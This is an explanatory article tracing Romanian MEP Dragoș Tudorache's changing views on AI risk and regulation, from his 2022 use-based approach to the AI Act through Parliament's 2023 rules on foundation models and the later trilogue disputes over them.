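# Dragoș Tudorache's public views on AI risk, foundation models and global AI governance

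## Tudorache's role and his views before ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian liberal politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. From 2020 to 2022 he also chaired AIDA, Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. In those years he wanted the law to govern risky uses of AI without imposing duties on the developers of general code. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he came to argue for duties on the developers of the most powerful models as well.

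Tudorache is a lawyer by training. He became a judge in 1997 and built and led the legal departments of two international missions in Kosovo from 2000 to 2005, according to Aspen Institute Romania's *Dragoș Tudorache*. At the European Commission he worked on migration and led a coordination and strategy unit during the 2015 crisis, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. He then joined the Romanian government of Dacian Cioloș, where he ran the prime minister's office, held the communications and digital portfolio, and served as interior minister from September 2016 to January 2017. In the European Parliament he belonged to the liberal group, Renew Europe. In 2024 he moved to the private office of Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission executive vice-president who had led that group. By May 2026 he was Séjourné's diplomatic adviser on economic security and tech sovereignty.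 The Commission lists relations with the United States and China among his tasks in that post, and cloud and AI among his sectors.

### How the EU makes a law and sorts AI by risk

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each work out their own version. In Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work and looks for a text that a majority of the political groups will support. Committees vote on that text before the full Parliament does. Two committees shared the AI Act, so Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were co-rapporteurs. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in trilogues to settle the final wording. A rapporteur has a good deal of influence over this process but cannot simply write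 his own opinions into the law.

Tudorache explained these steps to an American audience in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He expected Parliament to finish its version by the end of 2022 and hoped the trilogues would end by the close of 2023. Parliament took until June 2023, but the negotiators still reached a deal that December.

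He described the AI Act to Allen as a pyramid. The tip holds uses the EU would ban, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques or, with some exceptions for law enforcement, recognising faces in public spaces in real time. Parliament was adding predictive policing to the bans. High-risk uses sit below the tip, and the law allows them only if they meet set requirements. A company selling such a system would have to document it, enter it in a European database and explain to its users how the algorithm works. The Commission had put the list of high-risk uses in an annex so that the EU could keep it up to date. A smaller layer, with deepfakes as the standard example, carries only transparency duties.

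Everything else, which he estimated at "80 to 90 percent of all AI", would not be regulated. He gave no source for the figure. It is also a share of applications, which makes it a poor measure of how many people the regulated ones reach.

### An article and a book

Tudorache has given two accounts of what drew him to AI. He told CSIS that he had read an article while he was interior minister, which would put it in late 2016 or the first days of 2017. The article described how AI would change societies, economies and government. The part about government struck him most: states would have to become something like platforms, because citizens would expect public services in that form. According to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*, he told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that his interest began in 2015 with *Superintelligence*, in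 which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control and possibly cause human extinction. By the same account, Tudorache entered Parliament in 2019 determined to work on AI regulation if he got the chance.

Both stories can be true, but neither is complete evidence of his early view of extreme risk. He told the story about the article first, before ChatGPT made AI risk a common subject for politicians. It shows an interest in public administration but doesn't rule out worries about extreme risk, since Allen had only asked how he came to work on AI.

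If Tudorache remembered the Bostrom story correctly, he had encountered the argument for existential risk years before he held any power over AI law. Romania Insider reports that the book made him realise AI's potential and its dangers, but it doesn't specify which dangers, so it is unclear whether the argument persuaded him. He told the story in 2024, a year after signing an open letter on very powerful AI, and his later views may have affected how he remembered it.

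His statements in office are a better guide. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* reports that AIDA's members elected him chair by acclamation in September 2020, and that he named citizens' rights, bias and discrimination as his first concerns, along with a thriving industry. A year later he warned of social scoring, misinformation and coercion through technological dependence. When Allen asked him what would count as success ten years on, he said that people should feel comfortable in a world powered by AI, and contrasted this with governments that use AI to control citizens and "put them in different boxes". In all of these cases people or states do harm with AI, and none involves an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Whatever Bostrom's book did for his interest in the subject, it had little influence on the policy he was advocating.

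### The CSIS interview of 19 September 2022

CSIS's page for the interview has no date, but the date matters because an opinion about general-purpose software means something different before ChatGPT than after it. Romanians of DC's event notice, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache* (2022), lists the conversation for 19 September 2022. The notice shows only what was planned, but other details fit. Tudorache mentioned that the Czech Republic was chairing the Council, which it did in the second half of 2022. Allen thanked him for coming to Washington, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Roundtable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act with MEP Dragos Tudorache* (2022) places him there on 21 September. The interview therefore took place about ten weeks before ChatGPT's release.

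Tudorache started from the interests of individuals and argued that the law should leave a system alone if it does not affect people's rights or safety. This is why the pyramid has a large unregulated base. For high-risk systems he favoured self-assessment, in which the company itself checks whether it meets the requirements. He thought hiring an outside certification body would add a burden, and he wanted AI to power the European economy without the law holding the economy back. Other members of Parliament wanted outside assessors because companies might not check themselves honestly. He acknowledged the disagreement and said his job was to find the balance.

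Self-assessment relies heavily on later enforcement, which the Commission proposed leaving to national authorities. Tudorache opposed this and wanted a larger role for the EU. He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which companies working in several countries had faced different interpretations of the same rule. He also doubted that 27 governments could each hire enough experts in competition with the private sector. His amendments would have created a European AI centre to apply the law uniformly, with the member states on its board. He kept to this theme in a talk on 8 December 2022 that he called "Governance: the Key to Success in Regulating AI", which IEAI's *Governance* summarises.

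Tudorache wanted the centre to involve stakeholders, both AI developers and representatives of users, when officials decided on changes to the high-risk list. He argued that only people who work with the technology could keep the list in line with reality. This arrangement deserves more suspicion than he gave it, since he remarked later in the same conversation, laughing, that many interests were trying to get themselves exempted from the list.

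He put similar faith in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a company tries out a product with the regulator. He wanted companies to use them to find out which rules applied to their products. A company might learn that its credit-scoring tool had to meet the full set of requirements, or that its product in a high-risk sector had to meet fewer than it had feared. In the United States, Allen pointed out, a sandbox usually relaxes strict rules temporarily. Tudorache wanted sandboxes down to the municipal level, open to lone engineers as well as large firms.

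Allen then asked whom the Act would regulate along the chain from chipmakers to end users. Tudorache answered that a company is "regulation free" if its code is not yet on the market and has no effects on anyone. He said that if another company feeds that code with data and gives it a purpose on the Act's list of risks, the duties and liability fall on the second company, because it has made what Parliament's draft called a significant change.

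This works well enough for the developer he was describing, who hands over raw code that another firm still has to train, but it already described the leading language models poorly. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. The model was already trained on an enormous body of text, and a customer could use it with little more than a written instruction. OpenAI had supplied the data and entered the market but had chosen no particular purpose, so it would meet the first two criteria of Tudorache's rule but not the third. The later duties on models addressed this gap.

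### From rusted parts to job applicants

Allen applied the rule to an example from computer vision, software that interprets camera images. One company makes general vision software, and a second adapts it to recognise rust on industrial components. The second company sells the result to a factory or power plant that wants to know which parts to replace. Allen assumed that the second company would carry the duties.

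Tudorache agreed with the principle, but said that in this case all three would escape regulation. Looking at rusted parts involves no personal data and, in his view, does not affect the interests of individuals. He called this industrial AI and was fighting for a filter in the text that would exempt it. When Allen suggested that existing rules for industrial production would cover safety, he agreed. The exemption is more worrying for the power plant than for the factory, because a missed crack there can injure members of the public even when no personal data is involved, and their protection would depend on those older safety rules.

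The second company could instead train the same general software to score video interviews and sell the tool to employers. Hiring affects individuals directly, and the Commission had put it on the high-risk list. Under Tudorache's rule, the maker of the general software would still be free of regulation because it had not chosen the purpose. The company that built the hiring tool would have the main duties of documenting it, registering it, explaining it to employers as its users and, if he got his way, assessing its own compliance. If an employer bought the general software and adapted it to hiring itself, the employer would take on those duties.

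The hiring case also shows a weakness that is hard to see in the rust case. At an AIDA hearing in March 2021, US congresswoman Robin Kelly said that AI most often misclassifies people who are older, darker-skinned or female, and that bad data sets can be the cause. If the general vision software already has that fault, the company selling the hiring tool is responsible for it, perhaps without ever having seen the software's training data, while the company best placed to fix the fault would have no duty to do so.

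### Shared values, different laws, common standards

AIDA held this hearing jointly with Parliament's foreign affairs committee and its defence subcommittee, and the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021) records Tudorache's summing-up. He said the EU should start promoting its views, values and rules around the world while it was preparing its digital laws. He saw a stronger digital partnership with the United States as a key part of this, because both sides are based on freedom, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

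The EU and the United States soon had a forum for such a partnership. They launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at their summit in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Establish Common Principles to Update the Rules for the 21st Century*. It was meant to coordinate their approaches to trade, technology and economic questions and deepen trade between them, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021).

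Tudorache welcomed the meeting in a statement that IEU Monitoring republished. He wanted the EU and US to take a common position on global digital standards and to protect their supply chains from non-democracies. The TTC brought together commissioners and US cabinet members, and he asked for a parliamentary branch in which Parliament and Congress would work on "regulatory convergence". He also called for joint investment in ambitious technology projects. Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis reassure European Parliament on work of EU-US* (2021) reported that in late October he was still asking the two commissioners how Parliament could take part. Days later he led an AIDA delegation to Washington. Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021) reported that he then described common AI standards as central to the TTC, even though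 the two sides set standards differently.

Parliament adopted AIDA's final, non-binding report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The German conservative Axel Voss drafted it, so it is not a statement of Tudorache's own views, but much of it matches what Tudorache told CSIS four months later. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) calls for rules that are proportionate to the risk of each use and do not always regulate AI as a technology. It also calls for consistent enforcement across the EU and closer work with like-minded democracies.

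In statements from that day collected by IEU Monitoring (2022), Voss stressed global competition and Benifei stressed keeping Europe from becoming a surveillance society. Tudorache, speaking ten weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, said AI had become "geopolitical" and tied its rules to the struggle between democracy and authoritarianism.

By September 2022 he had developed this into a three-layer scheme. The first layer was the values that democracies share, which he thought the TTC had already confirmed. The second was their laws, which would differ because Europe is quicker to legislate than the United States. The third was technical standards, the detailed specifications that engineers build to, which the partners could write together. Companies in California and Bavaria would then develop AI to similar specifications whatever their legislatures did. Japan, Australia,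 India and South Korea could join later.

In 2021 Tudorache had wanted Parliament and Congress to work on regulatory convergence. A year later his scheme dropped that goal, and he told Allen that the layer between values and standards "cannot converge". That was probably realistic, but without a law requiring companies to follow a standard, they can ignore it when it costs them money. Within a year he would be pressing Americans on binding rules.

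The same thinking shaped his view of the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies and governments outside the EU to follow or copy its rules. With the GDPR, the EU had written its law first and watched others adapt. At the 2021 hearing, Kristin de Peyron of the EU's diplomatic service had still recommended using the pull of the single market, alongside cooperation with other regulators, to shape global norms for AI. Tudorache told Allen that this time the EU had to write the text close to its partners' thinking from the start if it wanted others to take inspiration from the AI Act, and that it should not think of itself as bestowing a model on the world.

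His test case was the definition of AI. Parliament was then divided between a broad and a narrow version, and he wanted to stay as close as possible to the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States and Japan. The definition in the final AI Act closely follows the OECD's, as he wanted.

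## ChatGPT and the call for rules on very powerful AI, late 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Parliament was still writing its version of the AI Act. The Commission's draft classified AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use for which a company supplies them, such as screening job applicants. The language model behind ChatGPT had no specific intended purpose, because it could rank applicants, summarise a contract or write a poem, depending on what someone asked of it. The draft's list of high-risk uses therefore could not be applied to such a model until a company put it to a particular use. The draft did cover ChatGPT as a chatbot and would have required its supplier to tell people that they were talking to a machine, but this duty did not affect how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

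*The EU AI Act*, an essay from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, calls this a "significant hole" in the Commission's draft and says fortunate timing gave Parliament the chance to fill it.

The Council was less fortunate in its timing, because governments negotiated its position before ChatGPT came out. Thomas Mangin of Agence Europe dates the position to 18 November 2022. The Council formally adopted it on 6 December, with a new title on AI systems that can serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The governments had in mind products such as image recognition software that another company builds into a live facial recognition system, an example given by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2022). The Council did not apply the high-risk rules to such software directly, but left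 the details to an implementing act, a follow-up measure that would come after a study of the likely effects. Developers therefore knew they might face duties but could not tell what those would be.

Tudorache expected the governments to return to the subject. In Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), published on 4 May, he said that in the previous autumn the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. "I think the reality has changed since the fall", he added, and he guessed that several governments agreed. He had been at least as cautious as the Council himself in September 2022, when he told CSIS that the duties should fall on whoever gives general code a risky purpose. The technology had changed less than his remark suggests, since GPT-3 had been on sale for more than two years, but ChatGPT was a better product that anyone could try for free, and it got ministers'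 attention.

### A draft law, then an open letter

Parliament's negotiators were writing rules for these models before they went public with their concern. A working draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), contains an article on the duties of the provider of a "foundational model". The drafters reasoned that a company that builds a product on someone else's model has no control over how the developer made it, a point Tudorache's 2022 rule had overlooked. They wanted developers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and reach appropriate levels of corrigibility, among other qualities. In AI safety research, corrigibility is how readily people can correct a system or shut it down.

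Two other ideas in the draft were more intrusive. Developers would have to run "know your business customer" checks, much as banks do, collecting an identity document and a promise to obey EU law from every company building on their model. A new European AI Office would set a computing threshold for "large training runs", record the ones it knew about and report each year on foundation models. The negotiators had dropped the customer checks by June.

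On 17 April, three days after the date of that draft, twelve members working on the Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. It was an open letter, not a resolution of Parliament, despite its title. The twelve made one promise and asked four things of others.

The signatories promised to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act, to complement those on high-risk uses, so the pyramid that Tudorache had described to CSIS would stay. The draft of 14 April already included rules for foundation models, so this was more an announcement than a new idea. The signatories never defined "very powerful artificial intelligence", the phrase they used throughout, and gave no threshold of computing power or ability. The draft didn't need a threshold, because it put duties on every foundation model.

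They then asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI.

The TTC was to draw up a preliminary agenda for this summit at its next meeting. The signatories added that Parliament and the US Congress had to be involved if the principles were to become regulation. This passage sounds most like Tudorache, who had asked for a parliamentary branch of the TTC in 2021. It is also more ambitious than his position at CSIS in 2022, when he had given up on EU and US laws converging and put his hopes in technical standards.

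The signatories asked democratic countries to reflect on how to govern, oversee and support the development of very powerful AI, and asked "other countries, including non-democratic ones" to exercise restraint. They did not ask the United States for restraint, which is odd because the leading models came from American companies. Reuters obscured this by merging the two groups in its report.

They wanted companies and laboratories to take more responsibility, make their models safer, be more transparent and talk more with regulators. They also wanted developers to "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building". Compliance would be voluntary. Tudorache's earlier warnings had been about people and states using AI to do harm. The letter he signed raised the concern that developers might fail to control AI, although it doesn't explain how that could happen.

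### The pause letter

The twelve were partly answering another open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technology figures, including Elon Musk, backed the request, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). TNW later counted over 26,000 signatories, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the letter, the institute warned of a flood of misinformation and of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans.

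The members of Parliament wrote that they shared some of these concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without naming any. They agreed with its "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". That is a generous reading, since the pause letter asked for a pause. Reuters printed "political action" instead of "political attention", which made the members sound firmer than they were.

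Tudorache called the pause letter "unnecessarily alarmist", though he agreed with its demand for political attention. TNW attributed the phrase to all twelve members, but the text they signed is milder.

The members' letter neither asked for a pause nor argued against one. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, openly rejected the idea. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) wrote, "Now is not the time to press the pause button", and argued that the EU should act quickly and control the risks through regulation. The timetable weakens his answer, because five days earlier he had told Parliament that the Act would not apply until 2026. A six-month pause would have depended on rival companies all agreeing to stop, but waiting for legislation meant the public had to rely on those same companies' goodwill for about three years.

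### Twelve signatures

The signatories came from five political groups:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune, Eva Maydell |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Marcel Kolaja |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | Dragoș Tudorache, Svenja Hahn |
| Socialists and Democrats | Brando Benifei, Petar Vitanov |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Kosma Złotowski, Rob Rooken |

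Nobody signed from The Left or from the nationalist Identity and Democracy group.

Tudorache's signature shows that he could accept every sentence, but not which ones he wrote or how much he cared about each. As co-rapporteur, he was in a good position to remove any he disliked. The plenary debate of 13 June, recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), shows how much disagreement lay behind the joint text. Benifei presented the law as an answer to existing rather than future risks. Voss complained of proposals driven by fear. Van Sparrentak wanted binding limits on large models in place of self-regulation, while Hahn, from Tudorache's own group, said that opportunity and risk always lie in the application. Maydell warned against "regulating the next big thing". Vitanov spent most of his speech on facial recognition.

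It is reasonable to attribute the proposals for a summit and a role for Congress to Tudorache himself, because he had argued for transatlantic rules before the letter and called for a "global framework" in the June debate. The clause about keeping control of AI is weaker evidence of his own views. He said in the debate that technology companies were beginning to fear their own products, but not that he expected anyone to lose control of them.

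### What became of the requests

The TTC met in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May 2023. The two sides discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, but did not set an agenda for a world summit. Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager promoted a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI developers. Two weeks later she told Parliament that voluntary commitments were useful until binding obligations applied. Benifei supported the code but warned that it could not replace binding rules.

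The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which he had convened instead of von der Leyen or Biden. Von der Leyen attended and Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris. China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks, but took on no binding duties. The declaration is close to the preliminary principles that the twelve had wanted, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that their letter influenced Sunak. Governments held further summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

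The promise to write rules for foundation models was the one the twelve could keep themselves.

### Parliament's rules of 14 June 2023

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", as quoted by Inside Privacy, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. (The final Act calls these general-purpose AI models.) Developers of these models had the same duties whether they sold access to the model, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

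Before release, the developer would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would have to check its training data for bias and involve independent experts in managing risks and testing the model. It would have to register the model in a public EU database, listing its data sources, computing power, abilities, test results and remaining risks. Developers of generative models would also have to make clear that content was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

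For the model behind ChatGPT, the difference from the approach Tudorache had defended nine months earlier would have been large:

| Situation | Tudorache's approach in 2022 | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prepares the model for release | OpenAI has no duties for the model itself | OpenAI assesses risks, checks its data, tests with independent experts and registers the model |
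| OpenAI offers it to the public as a chatbot | OpenAI tells people that they are dealing with AI | OpenAI also guards against illegal content and summarises its copyrighted training data |
| Another company turns it into a hiring tool | That company has all the high-risk duties | That company keeps those duties, and OpenAI gives it the documentation it needs to meet them |

Under the Council's text, OpenAI would have had to wait for the implementing act to find out where it stood between these columns.

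The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University checked how far developers already met the new duties. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) identified 22 requirements in Parliament's text and scored the main models of ten developers from 0 to 4 on 12 that they could assess from public information. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 48, as Tech Brew (2023) reported, and the highest-scoring model, the open-source Bloom, got 36. None of the ten developers explained which risks it had been unable to reduce and why, although the text would have required this.

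The Stanford researchers considered the 12 requirements achievable. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Bloom's scores on each requirement gives 42 points, so for most requirements one developer or the other was already doing what the text required. But many of the 12 concern disclosure, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out some of the most substantive duties, including the duty to reach appropriate levels of safety, interpretability and corrigibility. That duty is closest to the letter's request that developers keep control of their AI, and nobody had yet settled what level would be appropriate or how to measure it.

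In May 2023 Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, told a committee of the German parliament that the European Parliament's draft rules effectively treated every foundation model as high-risk. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, Hacker (2023) wrote that developers would have to assess dangers that might never arise, and that it would make more sense to manage risk in each concrete use. He feared that the cost would drive out smaller developers and leave the market to a few large companies. He still wanted some minimum standards for all models, such as transparency, and rights to information for the companies that build on them.

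Tudorache had made nearly the same argument to CSIS. It is convincing for a small developer whose model few people use, but less so for a model that thousands of companies build on, because all their products can inherit a fault in it. The developer's information may help those companies notice the fault, but they cannot correct it at the source.

More than 150 executives, from firms including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, also objected to the rules, warning in an open letter that the Act could drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe, as the Berkman Klein Center recounts. Just before the vote, Tudorache had described a more favourable reception to Parliament. He said that 300 media outlets had covered the earlier committee vote and that 99.6 percent of the reports were positive, according to the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023).

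### Had he changed his mind?

In the debate, Tudorache described the new rules as a product of foresight. He said he was proud that Parliament had written a preliminary set of rules for generative AI, and he spoke of "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on them. But according to the transcript, which is rough at this point, he also said that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". That fits his record better, since he had seen no need for such rules the previous September.

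Tudorache was arguably extending an old principle. In 2022 he had called a company "regulation free" if its code was not on the market and affected nobody. ChatGPT was on the market and affected millions of people, so the exemption never applied to it. His reason for regulating it was also familiar. He told Parliament that hundreds of millions of people, and millions of smaller companies, might use these models and that the models had to be safe. The rest of his programme changed little. He still wanted sandboxes, enforcement that did not repeat the mistakes of the GDPR, and rules worked out with like-minded partners. When he spoke in the debate of "AI alignment" as a geopolitical objective, he meant agreement between governments, not making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

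He did change his mind, though, about who should bear the duties. In 2022 he held that the developer of a general system had no responsibility for it, and that whoever chose a risky purpose for the system became responsible. By June 2023 he was defending a text that made the developer answerable for the model before anyone had chosen a purpose. He came close to explaining the change in his closing speech, when he said that leaders and policymakers had needed "a small demonstration provided by a powerful chatbot", though he didn't say that he had been one of them.

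## Catastrophic risk, powerful models and the other negotiators, July 2023 to March 2024

In October 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Tudorache told the Guardian that people might use AI to make biological hazards at home, and that developers could not pass all the blame to their users. But he attributed the talk of a risk to mankind to the technology companies, calling it their "own words, not mine".

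The biological example was more alarming than his earlier ones, which mostly concerned discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. But it still involved a person using AI to do harm, not a system escaping its makers' control. He had also cited the companies' fears in Parliament in June, as one reason it was the right time to regulate. Citing them helped him as a negotiator, because a company that warns about its own product is badly placed to argue against rules for it, and he did not have to defend the prediction himself.

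In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the leading laboratories. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual address that September (Csernatoni, 2023, *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe*). Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, suspected that such warnings fed corporate hype and drew policymakers away from more pressing risks. Tudorache used the warnings as a reason to regulate without saying whether he believed them.

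### Who answers for illegal output?

Tudorache also told the Guardian that developers would be legally responsible if their models produced illegal output. Parliament's June 2023 text gave him some basis for this, since it required developers of generative models to build in safeguards against illegal content. The text Parliament adopted in March 2024 does not impose that duty on all of these developers.

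Developers of the most capable models do have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The examples in the Act's recitals, explanatory passages that guide how officials and courts read a law, include the spread of illegal content and models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. The weapons example is close to Tudorache's own. A developer that ignores these risks can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

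That is a penalty for failing to manage a risk. It doesn't make the developer liable for each illegal answer, and victims have to seek compensation under other laws. On 12 March 2024, the day of its final debate on the AI Act, Parliament approved new EU rules on defective products, which treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective model might be able to sue its developer under these rules, but someone a chatbot falsely called a criminal would generally have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

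Tudorache was right that developers would not be able to put all the blame on users, but he overstated how far the Act itself would make developers responsible for what their models produce.

### Benifei and the shadow rapporteurs

In July 2023, Tudorache's co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, answered a question about extinction in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*. He told Vanham and Gordon (2023) that the existential risks described by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "are there" and should be neither underestimated nor "over-debated". He then said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". He objected to the subject when it distracted people from problems such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance.

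The two rapporteurs were therefore closer in their views than their best-known quotations suggest. Neither based the law on a prediction of extinction, and both wanted binding rules for large models. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the two had proposed in March 2023 to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Parliament had dropped the idea by June.

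Their views, and those of five shadow rapporteurs, compare as follows:

| Negotiator | Extreme risk | Rules on models | Police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tudorache (liberal) | Left such talk to the companies in October 2023, then raised "existential questions" himself in March 2024 | Strict duties, aimed at the most powerful models | Defended Parliament's ban on live use in public places, but expected a compromise |
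| Benifei (social democrat) | Real, but should not distract from present harms | Binding duties to be transparent and reduce risks | Opposed it in public places and saw no proven benefit for safety |
| Voss (centre-right) | Did not discuss extinction, but stressed that AI's results are hard to predict | Legal minimum standards, without burdening companies too much | Wanted police to be able to use modern technology |
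| Clune (centre-right) | Spoke only of AI serving humanity "and not the other way around" | Transparency as the "absolute minimum", plus oversight | Did not raise it in either plenary debate |
| Hahn (liberal) | Located risk in how people apply AI | Quality standards, without bans or a high-risk label | Opposed surveillance of public spaces |
| Van Sparrentak (Green) | Spoke of present harms, such as false suspicion of fraud | Mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators | Wanted a ban on live use in public places |
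| Lagodinsky (Green) | Wanted to control future developments "before they control us" | Welcomed the final rules, though he found the Act as a whole weaker than Parliament had wanted | Wanted a complete ban |

Most of these positions come from the plenary debates of June 2023 and March 2024. Voss gave his view on policing in JURIST's *Axel Voss of the European Parliament Discusses Europe's New AI Act* (2023). He also said there that the law is product regulation, but for a product that has "its own, so to say, life", so companies must keep watching what their systems do after release.

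Few of these negotiators discussed extreme risk, so it hardly divided them. Lagodinsky's language was the closest to Tudorache's, but he was also talking about innovation that makes Europe obsolete, so he may have meant economic decline. On models, they disagreed about how many developers should carry the heavier duties, and Van Sparrentak wanted to include far more than Tudorache did.

Facial recognition split them more sharply. Tudorache sided with the left and his fellow liberal Hahn against the centre-right European People's Party. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of that party, made its case in the European Parliament's June debate. He said 76 percent of the abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours. His group therefore wanted the police to be allowed to use the technology to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals. His figure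 shows why speed matters, but it is not evidence that facial recognition would find more of these children in time.

Earlier in the debate Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, had attacked the party's amendments with a story about soldiers who fooled a Pentagon detection system by somersaulting, hiding in cardboard boxes or dressing as a tree. He concluded that criminals would evade such systems and innocent people would suffer. His doubt is reasonable for terrorists but doesn't apply to abducted children, who aren't trying to hide from the cameras. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, made a better argument against the exceptions. He expected governments to start with terrorists and missing children and extend the technology step by step to other suspects.

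### A forecast and a revolt

On the eve of a trilogue on 24 October 2023, Tudorache named three main obstacles to agreement on the EU AI Act in an interview with Fleming-Jones for Euronews, *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*. They were police exemptions, foundation models, and governance and enforcement, including the size of fines. He expected the rules on models to stay in the text: "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears."

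He did expect the negotiators to narrow the rules' scope. The term "foundation model" had come to cover smaller models as well, and he wanted technical criteria to identify the powerful ones. He said ChatGPT would certainly still be covered because it was "at the top of the food chain". He preferred covering fewer models to weakening the duties.

His timetable was optimistic. He thought that if the October meeting went well, one more trilogue in mid-November could produce a deal, and Parliament might hold its final vote in January.

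The October meeting seemed to go well. Parliament's negotiators gave up on strict rules for all foundation models and moved towards a tiered system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* But on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy turned against any binding rules for these models at a technical meeting of the Council. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, said the following week that when he left the room he put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

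The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models in place of rules in the Act, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Companies that built high-risk applications would still have legal duties. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that OpenAI would have had to follow the Act for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4, the model underneath it.

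Meyer attributed the change of position to domestic industry. Germany was backing its AI company Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral. Cédric O, the Mistral co-founder who led its lobbying, had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before. Europe's creative industries lobbied on the other side because they wanted to know which works developers had used to train their models.

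The governments' proposal was also very close to the division of responsibility that Tudorache had favoured at CSIS in September 2022, although it included a code of conduct for the developer.

By November 2023 Parliament had rejected that division. Marietje Schaake, a former liberal member, warned that start-ups could face high compliance costs and liability for faults inherited from a foundation model. She proposed a tiered system with the toughest scrutiny for the most powerful developers.

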